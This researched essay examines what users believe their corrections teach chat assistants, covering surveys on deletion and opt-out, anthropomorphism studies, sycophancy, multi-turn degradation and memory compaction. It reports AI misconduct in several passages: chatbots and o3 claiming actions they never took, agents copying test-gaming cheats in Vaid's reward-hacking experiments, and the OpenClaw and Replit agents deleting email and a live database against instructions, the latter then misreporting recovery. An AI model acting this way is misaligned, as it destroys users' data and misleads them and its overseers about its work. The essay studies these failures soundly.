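The participants also kept playing in the new way after the researchers told them that their decisions no longer trained the AI. This suggests that training the AI had given them a habit, so people's behaviour may not show what they believe. Someone who patiently explains every mistake to a chatbot may think that it is learning, or may just be used to explaining mistakes. Kempton had the same difficulty inferring beliefs from thermostat settings. Treiman and colleagues later ran three more experiments, described in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When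 Training AI?* (2025), to find out whether people change their behaviour intuitively, because of social norms, or deliberately, to benefit themselves.

### Deleting chats and opting out

The best numbers on these beliefs are about undoing what the model has learned. For *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 UK adults who used a chat assistant at least once a month. The researchers showed them mock-ups of a settings screen and asked what would happen if they used each option.

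One option stopped the company from training models on the user's chats. When asked what it would do, 54% correctly said that the company would stop using their data in future but the model would keep the patterns it had already learned. Another 36% thought that opting out would remove those patterns too, and the other 10% thought the company would carry on training on their data. Since there were only three possible answers, some of the 54% probably guessed.

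The survey also asked when various things would happen after a user deleted all their chats:

| Expected result of deleting all chats | Immediately | Within days | Within weeks, months or years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user can no longer see the chats | 90.0% | 5.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| The company permanently deletes the chats | 76.4% | 11.8% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| The model loses the patterns it learned from them | 31.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 47.4% |

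Forty-three percent expected the model to immediately, or within days, lose what it had learned. Answers about deleting a whole account were almost the same. People seem to have expected deletion to work as it does with files, even though the model may already have learned from the deleted content.

"Never" is the best answer to the last question, but the others aren't equally wrong. A developer may eventually replace the model, so the few people who answered "within years" had some basis for it. Deleting a chat before the company trains on it can also keep the model from learning from it, as Anthropic's policy for Claude illustrates. A user with this in mind could easily have picked "immediately", because the survey had no answer for it. The question also assumes that the model has learned patterns from the user's chats, so the answers don't show how many people believe it has.

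Another part of the survey makes the 43% harder to interpret. Malki and colleagues described a situation in which information stays in a model after someone deletes the original, and 98% of participants thought it was possible. About half said they had already heard of it. Many people evidently accept that this can happen when someone spells it out, but don't apply it when they imagine pressing a delete button. If so, more careful wording on the button might correct the mistake fairly easily.

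These beliefs also matter to someone making a correction, though less than to someone trying to hide an embarrassing chat. Suppose the woman discovers that the website is respectable after all. She might delete the chat and assume that this removes her ban on it, but a saved note could survive. Garimella writes in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that users can delete such notes only if they know to look. Columbia Journalism Review also reports that chatbots can sometimes bring back memories that users have asked them to delete.

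In Malki and colleagues' survey, only 29% of respondents already knew they could opt out of training, and 7% had done so. Deleting chats was the most common precaution, at 31%, but many respondents misunderstood its effects.

### Having no effect at all

Some people think that correcting an assistant is useless, or don't realise they can do it. For *Feedback by Design* (2026), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what stops them from giving assistants good feedback. Eleven used assistants for complicated work such as coding and research. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, mostly used them for things like factual questions and clothing recommendations. People in this second group often gave up when a conversation went badly, and some said they hadn't known they could give feedback.

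Experienced users doubted that feedback works for a different reason, having tried it themselves. One said that even when he repeated his request, the assistant "apologized but repeats the same answer". Another said that when you correct a person, you can sometimes see in their eyes whether they have understood, which you can't do with an assistant. He lacked that status information, and the apology didn't provide it. In a consumer survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), a British woman said that when she corrects a chatbot and it replies that of course she is right, she doubts its reliability in general.

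People rarely give chat assistants feedback. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any. But people can have reasons for not giving feedback that don't depend on whether they think the assistant can learn, so the low rate doesn't show that they consider it pointless. Many of the other conversations may have had nothing to correct. The people Sharma and colleagues interviewed also described being too lazy to explain, not knowing how to put the problem into words, and finding it quicker to fix the answer themselves.

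The interviews were about success within the task at hand. They covered what goes wrong in conversations, how users try to fix it, what gets in the way, and how they judge whether their feedback worked. Someone who calls feedback useless because the assistant repeated its mistake two minutes later could still believe that the company will learn from the complaint, and someone whose correction worked could expect to have to make it again tomorrow.

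This belief is also different from cynicism about privacy, though the two are easy to confuse. The 10% in Malki and colleagues' survey who thought that opting out does nothing believed that the company would go on training on what they type, which is nearly the opposite of thinking that their words have no influence. One participant complained that even people who avoid the app are "still hoovered up as a data point".

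### What surveys of the public have asked

A representative survey could show how common these beliefs are, but the large surveys so far have covered related subjects instead. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. The report has a chapter on what Americans think AI is, which covers what first comes to mind, how much they have heard about AI and how confident they are in using chatbots, but not whether they think a chatbot learns from them.

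*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. In the survey, 45% thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses which words should come next. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct and 44% choosing the database. This isn't very surprising, because a chatbot's answers look much the same however it produces them.

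People who think a chat assistant's answers come from a database could easily misunderstand what corrections do. They might think that correcting an answer changes it for everyone, like fixing an entry in an encyclopedia. One person in the 2023 interviews, who thought that conversations join the material ChatGPT searches, was reasoning in roughly this way. But nobody asked respondents in the larger survey whether they thought corrections worked like this, and some might have assumed that only the company can edit the database.

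In Germany, *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* tested 1,013 people in June 2023 with 15 statements about AI that writes text. Of these people, 47% wrongly accepted that chatbots give good answers because they have learned to understand language like a human. This belief is close to an anthropomorphic mental model, but it concerns how chatbots became good at language. None of the 15 statements was about learning from users' chats.

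The closest survey is DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, from June 2026. Of 1,944 American adults, 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and offers a chat service, so it has an interest in showing that people don't know this. It drew the sample from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and region, and didn't weight the results.

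Malki and colleagues found much higher awareness, with 76% of their participants saying they had already heard that companies use chats to train models. Both surveys may be right, because the British participants all used chat assistants regularly, while the American sample included people who didn't. The British survey also began by explaining what training a model means. A person could know that a company trains on chats and still think their own correction will have no noticeable effect.

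No representative survey seems to ask people what they think a correction accomplishes. A useful one would need to ask separately whether a correction affects the rest of the conversation, the user's next conversation and other people's conversations, because someone who answers "yes, it learns" could mean any of the three.

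## Why do people treat an assistant as a person who learns?

Users may think a correction teaches an assistant something because they have spent their lives correcting other people, and an assistant replies to a correction much as a person would. Psychologists have a theory of why people bring human expectations to machines, and many experiments are relevant to it. There is less research on what assistants tell users about their own abilities, and very little on what they tell users about learning.

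### Three reasons to see a person

Anthropomorphism means seeing human characteristics, motives, intentions or emotions in something that isn't human. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed three factors in *On seeing human* (2007) to explain why people do this more with some things than others, and more at some times than others. Researchers still use their theory.

The first factor is what they call elicited agent knowledge. People know more about people than about any other kind of agent, so they start from that knowledge when reasoning about something unfamiliar, especially if it resembles a person. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a review of research on robots, lists a human-like shape, voice and gestures among the features that bring this knowledge to mind. A chat assistant may have no face or voice, but it uses language. The woman with the leaflet has told plenty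 of people not to do something again, and knows roughly what happened afterwards. She has much less experience instructing a program that predicts text. Bill could compare his thermostat to a gas pedal, but that is a poor comparison for an assistant that replies "Understood".

The second factor is effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict what another agent will do. According to the robot review, people are more likely to anthropomorphise when they feel anxious about an agent they don't understand and when predicting its behaviour matters to them. These conditions often hold when someone corrects a mistake. The assistant has just done something the woman didn't want, and she needs to know whether it will do it again. If she thinks of it as a colleague, she can immediately assume that it probably won't, because it has been told. She could get a better answer by thinking about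 context windows and saved notes, but only if she knows about them.

The third factor is sociality motivation, the desire for social contact. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo predict that people who lack connection with others will anthropomorphise more. This probably has little effect on someone writing about back pain. It could have more effect on a man who talks to a companion app every evening and has asked it not to mention his ex-wife. He may want to think it will remember, as a friend would.

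The theory predicts when people will anthropomorphise, but is less specific about which human abilities they will attribute to the thing. Experience with other software is another possible explanation. Someone who has noticed a video app adjusting to what she skips might expect the same of a chatbot, without thinking of either as a person.

### Feeling and learning

Thinking that an assistant has feelings is different from expecting it to learn from a correction. A spam filter can learn from the messages a user marks as junk, but hardly anyone thinks it minds being wrong. A person with severe amnesia has feelings but may not remember tomorrow what you told him today. So an experiment that makes people see more emotion in a chatbot doesn't show that they will also expect it to remember.

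Psychologists often divide what people perceive in other minds into two parts: experience, which covers emotions and feelings, and agency, which covers thinking, planning and intending. In *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, Waytz and Young (2014) tested whether people's goals affect which part they attend to. They asked Americans to imagine working for the government and dealing with an enemy country. Some had to predict what the country would do next, and others had to build a friendly relationship with it. In one experiment, 224 people divided $100 million between teams that would study the country's mental states. Those who had to predict its actions gave an average of $66 million to the teams studying agency, while those who had to build a friendly relationship gave those teams $60 million.

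The difference is modest, and a result about countries may not carry over to chatbots. If it does, a person who corrects an assistant to get better answers would think more about its plans and intentions than about its feelings. She could sincerely deny that it feels anything and still expect it to act on what she told it, as a person would. Even agency isn't quite the right measure, though, because something can make plans without keeping a record of yesterday's corrections.

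### Descriptions that change what people see

How someone describes a chatbot can change what users think of it, even if the chatbot stays the same. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked 310 people to talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour (*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*). They told one group that it cared about users' wellbeing, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. In the first group, 88% believed what they had been told, compared with 79% in the second and 44% in the third (MIT News, *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*). People who had been told the chatbot was caring also rated its advice more highly.

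Half the participants used a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model released before ChatGPT, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. The descriptions made more difference with GPT-3. People who thought the chatbot cared about them wrote to it more warmly and its replies became warmer, so their belief helped produce evidence for itself. The effect grew as the conversation went on. Something similar could happen with corrections if a user patiently explains a mistake, as she would to a trainee, and the reply sounds like one from a grateful trainee. The experiment didn't test this, since it was about the chatbot's motives and not its memory.

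*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments, four studies of how 2,702 American adults in total responded to a fictional assistant called Corion. In the first, some participants read that Corion was autonomous. For example, when a cool breeze cooled the room, it turned itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. Others read that it could not do such things. In the second, the descriptions differed in whether Corion was sentient, meaning able to sense and feel, and the sentient version enjoyed the breeze.

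Participants inferred abilities that the descriptions didn't mention. Those who read that Corion was autonomous rated its ability to feel about 30 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who read that it wasn't. Those who read that it was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. In the third and fourth experiments, where the descriptions covered both abilities, these differences were much smaller. Participants seem to have guessed at an ability mainly when the description left it out, and otherwise largely accepted what they read. Some chat users may reason the same way. They can see that the assistant understands a complaint and, unless told otherwise, may assume that it will remember the complaint too.

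That last step is a guess. After the description, every participant read about a working day on which Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake. Pauketat and colleagues then measured how much people thought Corion could think and feel, and whether they thought AI deserves moral consideration or is a threat. They report no results on whether people expected Corion to avoid the mistake in future.

An October 2026 experiment, *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, described an AI companion to people as either having a mind or not, then had them talk to it for 15 minutes. Both the description and their earlier beliefs about AI affected how suitable they found it as a companion. The researchers think people can reach this judgement in two ways, by seeing the AI as a useful agent or by seeing it as something that feels and responds to them. If so, two people could be equally attached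 to a companion app but have quite different ideas of what it does with their corrections.

### Warm replies and the word "I"

An assistant's manner also affects how human it seems. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 interactions between 115 people and chatbots that differed in warmth, competence and empathy. Chatbots seemed more human when they were warm and when they showed cognitive empathy (grasping another person's point of view). Competence made them seem more useful and trustworthy, but not more human. The effects were stronger for personal subjects, such as relationship advice, than for factual ones.

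A typical reply to a correction has both of the qualities that made chatbots seem human. It is friendly, and it usually restates the user's complaint in a way that shows understanding. Whether the next answer is better depends on competence, which is a separate quality, so an assistant could seem most like a person just after it has made a mistake.

Friendly, humanlike behaviour doesn't always make people see an AI as a person. *CompanionSim* (2026) tested companion-like behaviour on people in four countries and found that it made them rate the AI as less human, and like and trust it less. These reductions tended to be larger among women, older people and those who used AI less often. All the effects were tiny, though, and companion-like behaviour isn't the same as warmth.

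Some human-like language is hard for an assistant to avoid. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which one model played the user while researchers counted another model's human-like behaviours. In tests of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, words like "I" and "my" were so much more common than other signs of personhood that the researchers had to plot them separately. The tests counted words, so they can't show how those words affect readers. Still, "I'll remember that" suggests that one individual heard the correction and will be there next time. There may be no such individual, as Willison's account of identical copies on thousands of servers shows.

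### An acknowledgement, an apology and a promise

Suppose the assistant answers the woman's ban with "You're right, and I'm sorry. I'll do better next time." If a colleague said this, "You're right" would suggest that he had thought about her objection and accepted it, and "I'm sorry" that he regretted the mistake. She would learn from the promise what he meant to do, and he would be embarrassed if she caught him breaking it. He might still forget, but the person who apologised on Monday would also be the one choosing the sources on Friday.

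A language model can write "You're right" without checking anything. Researchers have found that some models readily abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it, so the woman might get the same reply even if she were wrong about the website.

She can learn even less from the apology. Models learn from human-written text, in which an apology often follows a complaint, and developers then train the models to be polite. The apology adds a few words to the context but otherwise has no effect on what the assistant does later.

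Only the promise is about the future, and "next time" could mean the next message, a conversation next month or the next person who asks about back pain. The wording is the same in all three cases. The assistant will probably keep the promise in its next message, but it may not in the other two cases.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes a rule for labelling chat messages in which an assistant misrepresents its abilities. The rule covers commitments the assistant can't plausibly keep, such as a promise to keep information private. It excludes statements with no identifiable practical meaning, such as one assistant's announcement that it had received a user's "entire core download". By this standard, "I'll never use that website again with anyone" would count as a misrepresentation, but "I'll do better next time" might be too vague. A vague promise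 can still mislead the woman, because she can easily take it to mean whatever she was hoping for.

### Links it couldn't open

Promising to improve is only one way an assistant can mislead users about what it can do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when people ask for something the assistant can't do. The researchers used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot's setup is public, so they knew it couldn't open web pages, run code, produce images or look up earlier conversations.

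They used language models to screen 11,429 English conversations containing code in Python, a programming language, and then reviewed the likely cases themselves. In 450 conversations, the user had written something that presupposed an ability the chatbot lacked. The researchers then searched its replies for explicit corrections, such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access". They found one in 138 of the 450 conversations, or 30.7%. The rate depended heavily on what the user wanted:

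| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations | Share with an explicit correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a web page or other online material | 221 | 25.3% |
| Working out a sum or equation like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% |
| Producing an image, chart, sound or video | 62 | 62.9% |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a text-only chatbot can easily write a plausible summary of a page it hasn't opened but can't fake a picture very well. Some of the difference also comes from how they chose the cases. They left out conversations in which a user asked for a chart and seemed happy with code that would draw one, so refusals made up more of the remaining cases. A search for set phrases also misses subtler warnings, such as a note that the code may need adapting to the website.

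Some replies described actions the chatbot never took. It listed "key points" from a linked page, but the page described a different method. It told one user that it had tested code on another website, and told a second user that it had set a reminder for a phone call in two days. When a user pointed out that its total didn't match the result of its own script, it said that manual calculations are prone to "human error".

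Only eight of the conversations were about memory across sessions. In one, the chatbot correctly replied that it kept nothing from one interaction to the next. In another, a user explained that his laptop had died during an earlier conversation about physics, and the chatbot asked whether he wanted to continue it, although it had no record of it. Five other users tried to wipe the conversation with a command, usually by typing "clear". One of them got the reply "Understood!", but the earlier messages were still there. None of the five was told that the command didn't exist.

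Eight is too few to say how assistants usually respond to questions about memory, and the low number doesn't mean that few users had the wrong idea. The method can only find beliefs that people reveal in what they type, and someone who thinks the chatbot has learned from her correction has little reason to mention it. Users may also have been testing the chatbot when they asked for something impossible. The researchers studied requests for missing abilities, so they didn't count how often the chatbot promised to do better after a correction.

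They did find a hint about why some mistaken beliefs last. Using IP addresses to roughly identify users, they found that 18% of those who expected the chatbot to read web pages did so in more than one conversation, while none of those who expected pictures did. Perhaps people stop asking once they can see that something hasn't worked. But users who met a clear refusal may have left instead, and the logs don't show which happened. If people correct their beliefs when they see a failure, they will be slow to learn that a chatbot hasn't kept a promise to remember, because that failure may not show until weeks later.

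### Asking the assistant about itself

The WildChat conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. Many assistants can now open links, run code and save notes, so several of the expectations that O'Brien and colleagues counted as mistaken would be correct today. But newer models can still misreport what they have done. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2025 report by the research group Transluce, which found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, and defended those claims when users objected.

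Changes in products also make it harder for an assistant to describe itself accurately. The statement that it keeps nothing between conversations was true on WildChat but would be false in ChatGPT with memory switched on, even if the same model wrote it. The model can reliably report whether it keeps anything only if the developer provides information about the product's setup, for example in the context.

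There doesn't seem to be a good test of how accurately current assistants describe their own memory and learning. The nearest is *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which asked models to predict their own behaviour and compared the answers with what they did. A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about capable AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better than its own answers did, scoring 0.35 against 0.24. The largest models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying what was particular to themselves. Training a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions, but it also changed the behaviour being predicted.

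A model with access to its saved notes may be better at reporting whether a product has saved a note than at predicting behaviour. But if the woman asks her assistant whether it will remember the ban, "Yes" could fairly describe what chat assistants in general can do and still be wrong about the one she is using.

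## What does a correction change within a conversation?

Within a conversation, a correction changes the text that the model works from. Suppose the woman with the leaflet asks for a section on exercises, and the assistant's draft cites the supplement seller's website. She bans the website, and the assistant apologises and sends a new draft without it. When she then asks for a section on posture, the model's input includes her first request, the draft with the bad citation, the ban, and the apology with the new draft. Training has made the model likely to respect a ban that appears earlier in the conversation, so the section on posture will probably leave the website out.

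The bad citation is still in the input, though, because her correction only adds a sentence further down. The next reply depends on both, and the correction doesn't always have more influence.

### Explaining the mistake or giving the answer

Over a few messages, thinking of the assistant as a person who follows instructions usually works well. A model can switch to metric units or a new citation style in its next reply without being retrained.

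*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well models improve flawed answers with and without a user's comment on the flaw. On examples from real conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. A small model fixed 53% with it and 26% without. Users may overestimate how much their comments help, since the large model often fixed the problem just by trying again.

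Corrections are much more effective if they include the right answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested open models on short factual questions and looked closely at 81 that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong even when asked again. Asking several more times fixed two of these errors. Starting a new chat fixed none, presumably because the mistakes came from the model's weights rather than the conversation. Supplying the right answer fixed 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording.

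The models also adopted many of users' plausible wrong answers, and some models usually copied the user's answer word for word. So if a user says a bridge opened in 1847 and the assistant agrees, she has learned very little about when it opened.

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several of Meta's Llama models could correct their mistakes when given an explanation but not the answer. Whenever one of them got a question wrong, a second model, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained what had gone wrong. Software masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The first model then tried again, up to ten times.

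Scores rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, even the best models ended up 15–25% below what they could have scored by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong, whereas we would expect a person to at least try a different one.

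Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the errors that the two versions of Claude still made at the end. Depending on the test, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to a failure to use clear feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. The 100% figures are weak evidence because AIME has only 30 problems and few errors were left. The researchers checked whether the models' confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps explained the failure to use feedback, but none did. The models are now well over a year old, and newer ones may use feedback better.

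### Giving in or checking again

Users also challenge correct answers. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model drops a correct answer just because the user objects, and they often measure it by counting how many answers change. But that count can include cases where the model found a real mistake.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Huang and Zhang tested eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line of pushback, and compared the result with a replay that left the line out. On moral questions, some models were swayed more by a user who stated the opposite opinion, and others by a user who mildly challenged the answer without offering another. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often after an opposing opinion and 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases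 were 13.1 and 21.7 points.

These moral questions had no official right answers, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to most kinds of pushback by reworking the problem. The share of its replies with visible calculations rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. Users therefore can't assume that two models from the same company, as these are, will respond to pushback in the same way.

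Huang and Zhang ran most of the models with extended reasoning switched off, which may matter a lot. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) challenged four small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before settling on an answer. With up to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy didn't improve.

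Lee gives a simple formula for whether a challenge helps overall. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and *k* the share of right answers that it drops, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

The challenge raises accuracy only if *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), which is about 76% for Qwen3-4B with long replies on these questions. If the model had started at 90% and changed its answers at the same rates, the challenge would have lowered its accuracy by about 8 points, because it would have had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. The rates vary with the questions, though. On an easier set, the model started at 85.9%, dropped only 3.6% of its right answers, and still gained accuracy.

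Other tests on small models found worse results. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), pushback made the models abandon 42–43% of their right answers and correct only 12.5–14% of their wrong ones. Room to reason does not always prevent this. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put reasoning models under repeated pressure and found that the strong ones most often failed by reasoning correctly and then stating the wrong answer. Their written reasoning gave no sign that they were just humouring the user.

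An apology from an AI model doesn't reliably mean that it has changed its answer. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, collected 32,340 replies from 14 models whose answers a simulated user had challenged. About a third of the replies contained an apology, and 58.7% of those kept the original claim. Replies without an apology kept it only somewhat more often, at 68.1%. Models apologized in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones.

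Keeping the claim was often right, since about 96% of the models' initial answers to factual questions were correct. But a user who reads "I apologise for the confusion" may assume that a corrected answer follows, when the model may just repeat the old one.

### Getting lost over several messages

Many corrections add something the user forgot to mention at first. Models are worse at handling these corrections than we might expect from how well they follow a single instruction.

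In early 2026, Philippe Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward on tasks whose details were spread over several messages. On average, the models did 33% worse than when they got the same details all at once, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The loss was 39% in the team's original study of 15 older models. Some of the newer models lost only 10–20% on Python programming tasks.

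The original study, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by Laban and Hayashi (2025), split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and had another model play a user who revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The simulated user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later gives the numbers. A model that hasn't yet heard about the melting might answer three hours. It then has to drop that answer and work out the correct one, which is five hours.

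Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 conversations, repeating each task ten times. When the models didn't have the full instruction at the start, their best attempts were only moderately worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. The models tended to propose complete solutions too early, guess at missing details, and rely too heavily on their earlier answers.

The researchers also tried repeating what the user had said, with two OpenAI models on four of the tasks:

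| How the model received the details | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message restating everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final message in the last row also told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong. Although that message contained everything needed for the task, GPT-4o scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when the same pieces arrived in a single message with no conversation before them, most likely because the earlier wrong solutions were still in the context. Thinking of the assistant as a person is misleading here, because a person who hears "forget all that, here is the whole problem again" can usually start afresh.

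The Decoder reports that the researchers suggest asking the model to summarise the user's requests and then starting a new chat with the summary. This should help if the earlier conversation is the problem, but not with mistakes like the ones Tran studied, which recurred in a new chat.

These experiments used simulated users, who never changed their minds or went off topic. Laban suspects that real conversations go worse. Tests with more natural follow-ups also show declines. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% to 68.6% by the second follow-up. These results are harder to interpret because the follow-up questions may be more difficult, and *ToolTurns* warns that its scoring method may have affected the decline. Laban's experiments are better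 evidence that the conversation itself causes declines, because the task is the same in every version.

### Copying a rejected example

A mistake in the context can influence a model even if someone else made it and it is marked as rejected. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments on this with AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In many experiments, agents could also read their teammates' code, usually with each submission labeled as accepted or rejected.

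Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of its agents cheated, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. In a separate experiment, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record, 59 (34%) cheated too.

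Vaid concludes that rejection "offers little protection". This is a little too strong, since the 34% cheating rate after a rejected cheat is far below the rates after accepted ones, although the figures come from different experiments. But 34% is also far above the 7% for agents working alone, so an agent that saw a rejected cheat seems to have been more likely to cheat than one that saw nothing.

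A rejected example can have this effect because the agent can still copy the method it contains, and language models readily reuse solutions they find in their context. In these problems, every honest solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat might be the only code an agent had seen that passed it. The rejection label was also a weak sign of disapproval in most of the experiments, because the software automatically rejected any code that failed the tests, including honest code.

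Still, agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record labeled it as accepted, and they often gave this as their reason. Vaid suggests that an accepted example shows agents that the cheat is allowed as well as how to do it, and compares this to people breaking a rule after seeing others get away with it.

None of this changed the model's weights. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that stayed in the same conversation cheated again on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the difference disappeared.

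Explaining what was wrong worked better than a label. When the record had no labels, a chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. The same message did much less when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, and 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. Whether agents copy a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested rejected cheats only on GPT-5.6 Luna, so we don't know how many other models would copy them.

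The woman has less to worry about, because her ban is a much clearer signal than an automatic label and a citation isn't a trick for passing a test. But if she pastes in three bad paragraphs and says "nothing like these", she also gives the model three paragraphs to imitate. Describing what she wants may work better.

### Losing an instruction

When a conversation gets too long for the context window, the product has to shorten it. Some products drop the oldest messages, and others have a model replace them with a summary, which developers often call compaction. Either method can easily lose a standing rule, because the user often states it only once, near the beginning. A summary might mention that the woman is writing a leaflet on back pain and has finished two sections, but omit that she banned a website. She may have no way of noticing, because the ban can still be on her screen after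 the model stops receiving it.

Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, described a case like this in February 2026. She had told an agent running on the software OpenClaw to check with her before acting on her email, but it began deleting messages from her inbox without asking. By her account, the instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out the instruction. She also said she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. Her explanation fits how these systems work, but it is her own diagnosis, not an independent finding.

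A model can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context. Laban and Hayashi found that models gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to the ones in between. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of web design through conversation, Claude 4 Sonnet did well in early turns but much worse as the context grew. Shortening its outputs helped, but it still did far worse than when it received the whole task at once.

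The best-known example of an agent breaking a rule like this is from July 2025, when the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted his live database during a freeze on changes, although he had told it repeatedly not to change anything without permission. Afterwards it cited his rule and said it had "panicked". It also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

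The rule was probably still in the agent's context at the time of the deletion, since the agent could cite it afterwards, but the software might have retrieved it again when Lemkin asked what had happened. The agent's statement that it panicked doesn't help explain the deletion, because a model can write a plausible account of a mistake without any record of what caused it.

Yue and Lemkin both saw an agent do what they had forbidden, and the two failures look the same to a user. Telling them apart requires checking the exact text the model received just before it acted, which developers can often do but ordinary users usually can't. If the instruction was missing, repeating it puts it back, at least until the next compaction. If it was there, repeating it may help, but Lemkin had already done that. For an action as destructive as deleting a database, having the software block the agent is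 safer than relying on an instruction in its context.

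## What carries over to the next conversation?

The model's weights are usually unchanged when a user opens a new chat, so a correction from last week can affect today's reply only if the product saved some version of it and adds that version to the context.

Suppose a physics student tells his assistant, "Use metric units in my lab reports." A week later he opens a new chat and types, "Help me write up Thursday's pendulum experiment." His instruction has to get through five steps before it can affect the reply:

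1. The product selects the instruction from the conversation as something to keep.
2. It rewrites the instruction as a short note, or indexes the whole chat so that software can search it later.
3. It stores the note with everything else it has kept about him.
4. When he sends the new request, it retrieves the note.
5. It inserts the note into the context, and the model uses it to write the reply.

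### Where the instruction can get lost

The product may never save the instruction. Current products save many things without the student having to say "remember this", but the software could easily treat his sentence as applying only to the report he was writing that day.

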